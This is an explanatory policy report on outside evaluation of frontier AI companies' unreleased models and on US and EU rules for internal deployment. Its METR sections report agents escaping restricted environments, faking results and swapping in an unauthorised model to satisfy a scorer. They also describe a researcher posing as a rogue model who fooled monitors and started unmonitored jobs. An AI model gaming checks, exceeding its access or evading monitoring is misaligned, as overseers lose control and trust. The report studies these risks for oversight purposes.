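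The broadest outside study of unreleased models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

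METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It borrowed a framework from criminal investigations and asked whether the agents had motive, opportunity and means.

Most of the evidence on motive came from cheating. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a restricted environment or faking results. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one very hard programming task. Companies report much lower rates because most of their tasks are easier.

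One of these cases shows why an agent might want its own computing power. The task required Opus 4.6 to use GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only the results, so it used a free model it found online instead. An agent that runs short of computing power could start a rogue deployment for the same reason. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The evidence therefore supports a motive for small thefts of resources much better than a motive for taking over a company.

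The best evidence on opportunity came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. Staff often let agents use staff permissions, and Rein found that an agent could start computing jobs that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. Such a job might be enough to run one copy of a frontier model unnoticed. He also disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and suspected that 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws he reported within a day.

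This would have been harder for a real model than it was for Rein, because the strongest models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down where monitors could read them. METR thinks the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes. Rein expected a rogue Claude to last a few days, or at most weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their model weights more protection by requiring a second person's approval. Google DeepMind planned to add a similar requirement, but 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta. Only Anthropic had let someone test its monitoring from inside, so outsiders could not tell whether the other companies' monitoring was better or worse than Anthropic's.

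The agents' abilities were very uneven. The best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 to 20 hours, but they were poor at strategy and concealment. Rein wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to get around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, but made nothing in any of its four runs.

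METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The Hugging Face attack in July was an early test of that forecast. It involved too many agents to count as small. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening, as METR's conclusion would suggest, but that conclusion assumed an active investigation, and OpenAI was slow to start one. NPR reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who led the METR study, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

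### The terms METR accepted

The four companies could not veto METR's public report, but METR gave them other ways to control it. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions.

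METR says it agreed to this arrangement because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. That dependence affected both the withdrawal rule and METR's willingness to object to cuts. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The withdrawal rule means readers can't know whether more than four companies started the exercise. A company with very poor monitoring would have had the most reason to leave, so the published results could make the industry look safer than it is. But the four that stayed did allow METR to publish an uncomfortable conclusion about all of them. The lack of comparisons between companies is a more certain loss, because a legislator who reads the report can't learn which company most needs to improve.

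A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions but agreed that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it appears not to have published a second report covering several companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives new METR results, but for public models. METR has meanwhile studied one company, Anthropic, much more closely.

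### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and records. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on September 12 that his company would do the same.

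On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

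The last exception could matter because METR relied on information about the models' design to find that they had to write down their reasoning, which made monitoring likely to work. If Anthropic withheld such details for a future model, METR might not be able to reach the same finding. Anthropic could avoid this problem by telling METR whether the model has to write down its reasoning, without revealing the rest of the design.

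Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and don't need permission. METR, at the highest level, has access close to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

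METR's terms have varied a good deal from one study to another:

| Study | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March | Best internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could withdraw silently or remove non-public information |
| Pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public version limited to a broad summary; METR could not disclose what OpenAI cut |
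| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review, but removed nothing |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Could remove any non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had |

Anthropic had the strongest formal power over the October review but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic's comments led only to minor edits and did not change their conclusions. The reviewers had seen little beyond a document Anthropic wrote, so their review may have contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide.

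METR had much deeper access for its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic also cut far more from it, including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

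The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, revealed three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

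The unreleased models were important to that estimate. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the internal models makes that argument very hard to defend.

Staff using the strongest internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight. If staff really were 12 times as productive at the work that limits progress, the models would probably have improved much more than 1.9 times as fast.

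Anthropic's rules set a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose AI caused two thirds of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace about 1.6-fold at METR's central estimate of 1.9, short of doubling, and 2.2-fold at the top of METR's range. Outsiders can see that Anthropic is near the threshold, but some of the evidence that might show which side it is on is secret.

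OpenAI's main exercise took place before Altman's pledge, from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to test its monitoring of AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found several new flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

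On October 9, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It is unclear whether OpenAI has signed the contracts.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before it gave METR employee-level access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

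A group of evaluators objected to arrangements like this in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The concern is reasonable even if Accenture's staff are honest. Their employer could lose a valuable partner over a harsh report, and readers can't know whether that risk affected the wording.

Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own money. Using their own money would remove one source of pressure, but METR's experience shows that an evaluator can also depend on a company for access. A public promise to admit evaluators helps a little, because a company that ended the arrangement would have to explain why.

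Evaluators also create a security risk because they add to the number of people with inside access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report mentioned by CNA. During the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers had company escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. These precautions make theft harder, but an escort could also make employees less willing to speak openly.

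### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the dismissals, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

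Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. The three asked OpenAI's safety leadership to stay committed to outside evaluators and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

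OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also agreed with their recommendations about monitoring.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document without the necessary approval, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is sympathetic to the researchers but also quotes a post in which Korbak criticised OpenAI and said he was very happy to be allowed to do so. The post supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, but it is weaker evidence of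 how OpenAI treats staff who work with evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair.

The dispute may make outside evaluation harder, whoever is right. Evaluators need employees to explain unfamiliar systems and tell them where to look. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, their safest choice is to say little. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator.

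Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that he had seen AI systems improve very quickly while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Outsiders can learn from a resignation like this how worried an informed person is, but they learn few facts about any particular model. Anonymous sources such as Mills's can be more specific, but their claims are harder to check.

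### A confidential warning about encryption

On December 2, the NSA urged government agencies and businesses to move immediately to stronger encryption. It did so after leading AI companies privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA wants wider use of its recommended "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. Quantum computers are still in development but could break much of today's encryption.

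The public knows very little about what the companies found. *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the NSA describing "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use. An official declined to say which companies had reported them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported the call for an upgrade, but that does not mean all three had found something.

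Anthropic published one discovery that week. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on November 30 the company described a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption. The threat is largely hypothetical for now. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have said which models were involved. Unreleased models are a plausible guess, because they produced several of the major mathematical results of 2026. But a public model might have found these weaknesses, and researchers may have done much of the work themselves.

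In this case, confidential reporting let officials warn people to upgrade without telling attackers how to exploit the weaknesses. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and an upgrade can't protect what they have already copied, so waiting until everything was fixed would have given them more time to copy data. But the public has to trust officials about how serious the problem is. The NSA spoke of a "significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other government bodies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but outsiders lack the details to decide how worried to be.

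### Secrecy and oversight

The facts outsiders most need to judge a company's safeguards are often those that would help someone defeat them. A precise public account of which actions OpenAI's monitors missed would let experts judge how serious the problem was, but it could also help an intruder avoid the monitors. Models may learn from it too, since companies train them on large amounts of public text.

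Delaying publication works well for problems that a company can fix. The OpenAI pilot ended in August, and the evaluators published their summary in October, after OpenAI said it had patched the flaws. Once somebody has confirmed the repairs, publishing the details does little harm to the company's security. Delay works less well for research methods, which may still help a rival a year later. It also works poorly for evidence about fast progress, because the public may need that evidence before the next model exists.

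Vetted access lets a few trusted evaluators see material that the company won't publish. This is enough when they have a clear question to answer, such as whether two people must approve every use of the weights. Readers then need to trust only that the evaluators looked carefully and reported honestly.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside review is much less satisfactory when the experts themselves don't know how to interpret what they see. Cotra thinks outside groups can usefully verify safety claims, but warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

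In its November study, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they never saw it. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish methods that could speed up its rivals, since faster rivals could make the whole field more dangerous. But withholding them also protects its commercial lead, and outsiders can't easily tell why Anthropic made a particular cut.

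A sensible compromise would be for Anthropic to give the same private evidence to a second evaluator with no ties to the first. If the two disagreed, the public would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute, without Anthropic's rivals learning its methods. But more people would know the company's secrets, so it would have to protect them at the evaluators' offices as well as its own.

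## What the law requires before a model is released

Outside evaluators such as METR work in AI companies by invitation, and a company that dislikes their findings can stop inviting them. A law can require a company to report on a model it would rather not disclose. Every such law needs a trigger, the event that starts the duty to report. Lawmakers have used four triggers: training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, and having an incident.

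AI laws usually impose duties on a developer when it releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this choice to product law, in which a firm's duties begin when it sells what it has developed. An internal model can do important work for years without being released or sold.

This section compares the rules using a hypothetical California company that trains a model capable of serious cyberattacks and uses it only for its own AI research. The company earns more than $500 million a year from older models, so it counts as a large developer under most of the laws below.

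### Duties that begin with training

No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the rules for nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and for drug companies, which must submit their trial plans before testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The imaginary company therefore has duties as soon as training starts, although the state can't stop the training.

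SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and by its own staff, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A company could comply by describing modest security and then providing it, even if a criminal gang could defeat that security.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adds a registration requirement. A large developer must file a statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If all the imaginary company's computers and researchers were in California, it would probably have no duties under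 the Act, but having even one research team in Manhattan could change that.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty to notify can therefore arise before training ends. Whether it applies to a model that the developer never intends to sell depends on how a wider dispute about the Act is resolved.

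The revenue thresholds leave another gap. A company that kept every model in-house might have billions from investors but almost no revenue. Under SB 53 it would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not need to publish a framework or report on internal use. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make a single product, could be such a company. A threshold based on spending would cover such companies better.

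### Duties that begin with internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the clearest attempts to regulate models that only staff use. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

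Neither law defines "extensively". The imaginary company might begin with 20 researchers trying the model for an hour a day and, a month later, have thousands of copies running experiments overnight. Most people would call the second use extensive, but neither law sets a number of users, hours or tasks at which use becomes extensive. The company can make a reasonable case for waiting, especially if it calls the early work testing.

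SB 53 also requires the company to send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the company can propose "another reasonable schedule" to the office, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Even a quarterly summary can leave out important changes to a model. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to more tools every day in February. By March the model's abilities may be very different, but each change may have been too small to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The state then receives a summary without the underlying test results.

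The public sees even less. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
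| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Internal use | Review before extensive use; confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Review before extensive use; confidential quarterly summaries |
| Registration | None | Every two years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
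| Required outside audit | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks | No provisions in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

*United States*, Tam's survey of the new state laws, says that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its framework, which California and New York mostly have to take on trust. But the audit would not assess whether the framework is strong enough, so the imaginary company could pass if it had promised weak safeguards and provided them.

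*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify what the companies claim. According to the report, California has yet to settle several basic questions about how to apply the law, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

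Kwon and Casper are more sceptical about verification. They find that neither state's law includes an independent way to check whether a company's summary matches what happens inside it. Both accounts can be right if California can use its existing powers to develop the ability to check. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The imaginary company's strongest reason to keep its model in-house would be to use it for that kind of automation.

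### Whether European law covers internal use

The term "internal deployment" doesn't appear in the EU's AI Act. The Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which is defined to include supplying a system "for own use". But for general-purpose models, the main clause covers only placing on the market. A company could argue that the rules for models don't apply to its internal model because it has never put that model on any market.

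Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this reading is unpersuasive. Staff usually use a system that combines the model with tools, permissions and other software, rather than the bare weights. Once a company puts that system into service for its own use, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. Recitals, the explanatory text before the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the law but don't bind them as articles do.

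The imaginary company's best reply comes from the same recital, which exempts a developer's own model from the duties for models when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model capable of serious cyberattacks would probably belong to that group, so the recital as a whole favours applying the duties to it. The company could still claim that the sentence on systemic risk only governs models that the Act already covers.

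The law also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On Apollo Research's narrow reading, a model built to study how deception arises in AI might qualify, but one that helps design the company's next commercial product would not. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and Apollo Research thinks it ends when internal deployment begins. Both readings leave room for a company to keep describing daily use of its model as testing.

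Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model and its output are used. The Act would be hard to apply if the imaginary company used its model only in California and nobody in the EU used the output. Giving staff in Dublin access could bring the system within the Act's scope. Apollo Research argues that sending them the model's output could be enough, even if the computers stayed in California. That reading would give the Act a very wide reach, and Apollo Research accepts that whether the Act applies to internal models is still an open question.

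The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties than California does. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models' weights and physical infrastructure. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to reassess them when the model gains tools or computing power. This suits an internal model that changes constantly better than a fixed timetable would, but the company decides whether a change is large enough to require reassessment.

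The Code can't settle the dispute about scope, because it covers only models that fall under the Act. It also ties the most detailed document, the Model Report, to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for an internal model, European officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's risk management procedures, along with reports of serious incidents. Officials may therefore not know what the company's strongest internal model can do.

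### Duties that begin with release

California and New York both require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that never gives third parties access to its model never has to publish a report about it, however dangerous the model becomes.

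The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal proposal from September 2025, has a similar enforcement gap. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from developers of very powerful models, including unreleased ones. But its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would have little effect on a company that never releases its model. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could ask for it, and Kwon and Casper point out that there are few signs of an internal model for officials to notice.

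Federal policy under President Trump has also focused on release. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). An earlier draft with a 90-day window was reportedly shelved after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The administration does not appear to have published its framework for this access, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or what happens if officials find a serious problem.

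In practice, the arrangement has looked less voluntary. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but began with a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch in July. In June, Washington also forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

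The legal basis for such restrictions is unclear. In August, senators asked in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, which laws the administration intended to use, how those laws fitted with Executive Order 14409, and which officials would decide. They also asked whether the administration would use export controls to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Such controls could affect an unreleased model, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals, but they would limit who could use the model without making it safer.

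None of these federal steps gives the imaginary company a clear duty. It plans no release, so the government has no 30-day window to examine its model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting, perhaps by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that would hold back unsafe models and let safer ones reach the public. That vetting would also miss a model that is never released to the public.

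The White House accord of September 29 is less closely tied to release. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor of those controls could in principle examine how a company handles its unreleased models. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the federal task force under Jay Clayton has since given the companies until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The deadline for the oversight committee is January 31, 2027. These dates make it easier to check which companies keep their word, but outsiders can't tell from them how much an auditor may see. A company could also hire an auditor on narrow terms just to meet the deadline.

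### The incentive to keep models inside

A company has some reason to delay release if releasing a model means public reports, a government review and the risk of a ban, while using it internally means a confidential summary. It could use the model to design the next one, and release a model only when the benefits justified meeting the stricter requirements. Rules meant to protect the public could then lengthen the period in which only the developer has the model.

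The strength of this incentive depends on how the company makes money. A company that relies on subscriptions loses a month of sales during a 30-day review. It loses much less if the model is mainly valuable for research, because staff can use the model throughout the review.

There is little direct evidence that companies already behave this way, and they have other reasons to keep models in-house. The incentive is still a good reason to impose some duties on internal use. If a company faced the same safety review before using a model for its own research as before selling it, it could not avoid the review by keeping the model in-house.

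That solution would slow harmless work as well as dangerous work, because researchers try out many versions of a model and each would need a full review. A rule could instead apply when a model passes a set level of ability, is given permission to change important systems, or starts doing a large share of the company's research. Lawmakers would have to define those events more precisely than California and New York have defined "extensive" use.

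### Duties that begin with an incident

Incident reporting rules can apply to unreleased models. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services and say whether each involved internal use (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law defines the term much more narrowly than a reader might expect.

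Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. If a foreign agency copied the imaginary company's model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers deliberately limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This means companies don't have to report every alarming test result. But it is a poor rule for stolen weights, because the best time to warn people is before anyone uses the model to hurt them.

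A model's deception of its developer can count even if no one is injured. It counts only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is doubtful that OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under this definition. Nobody was hurt, and breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception. A regulator could argue that the agents disguised their actions and had become much more dangerous, but OpenAI could reply that most of the deception was aimed at the test's automated scorer.

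New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but neither helps until the company recognises what has happened. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, a week after the attack ended, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a shorter deadline. If both laws had applied to the attack, New York would have required a report around July 23 and California by August 4.

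The Code of Practice is broader. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights, within five days of learning of them, even if no one has died or been injured. Kwon and Casper say this reporting applies throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it. If the imaginary company fell under the Act and had signed the Code, the European Commission could learn of a theft that California officials never heard about.

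California's reports have limited value for the public. Nobody can obtain them through public-records requests, and even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries, which could show that a kind of incident is becoming more common but will not name companies.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would not have covered that attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a powerful system be slowed or stopped, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack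 began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone. The bill also requires that the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, a condition no purely internal model could meet.

### What Anthropic must tell investors

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and now has disclosure duties that don't depend on AI law. It must publish regular reports on its finances and the main risks to its business, and must describe each year how it manages cybersecurity threats. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have the same duties.

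A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model's weights would very probably be material, because the model is among the company's most valuable assets. Securities law could therefore force Anthropic to disclose a theft that SB 53 would not require it to report to the state.

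The rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own computers or information, so it might not apply if a model attacked someone else and left those unharmed. Anthropic would still have to mention such an attack if leaving it out made its other statements misleading. The company also can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed, and it makes the first judgement about which incidents are material.

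Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. Such warnings are partly a legal precaution, since they make it harder for shareholders to claim they weren't warned. They become more informative once something has gone wrong, because American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had already happened.

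Securities law exists to protect investors, though, whose interests can differ from the public's. An internal model might pose a serious danger to outsiders and still improve the company's prospects. If the imaginary company had no public shareholders, it would not have to file these regular reports.

### Protection for staff who report problems

Staff are often the only people who could tell the authorities about an internal model. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers monthly.

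SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many of the people who might see a problem first. An engineer who runs the data centre, or a researcher who only trains models, may not count as working on safety risks. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, so the contractor with access to Mythos Preview would have had no protection for reporting what the online group was doing.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues, but not those who take confidential information to a journalist or an outside evaluator. If OpenAI dismissed three researchers partly for what they told outside safety organisations, as two of them suggested, SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations. A company can promise its staff more freedom than the law requires.

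The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper, but New York's general labour law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. Connecticut has passed a narrower AI law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, federal law also protects its staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include a false public statement about the security of a model.

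### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Three proposals were under discussion in early December 2026: a revised version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues say all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most in who checks the models and how early.

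| Bill | Who checks the models | Main federal power | Treatment of internal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Disclosure and audits when AI does most of the work of building new models |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Licensing: a model needs approval before release | The licence is tied to release |
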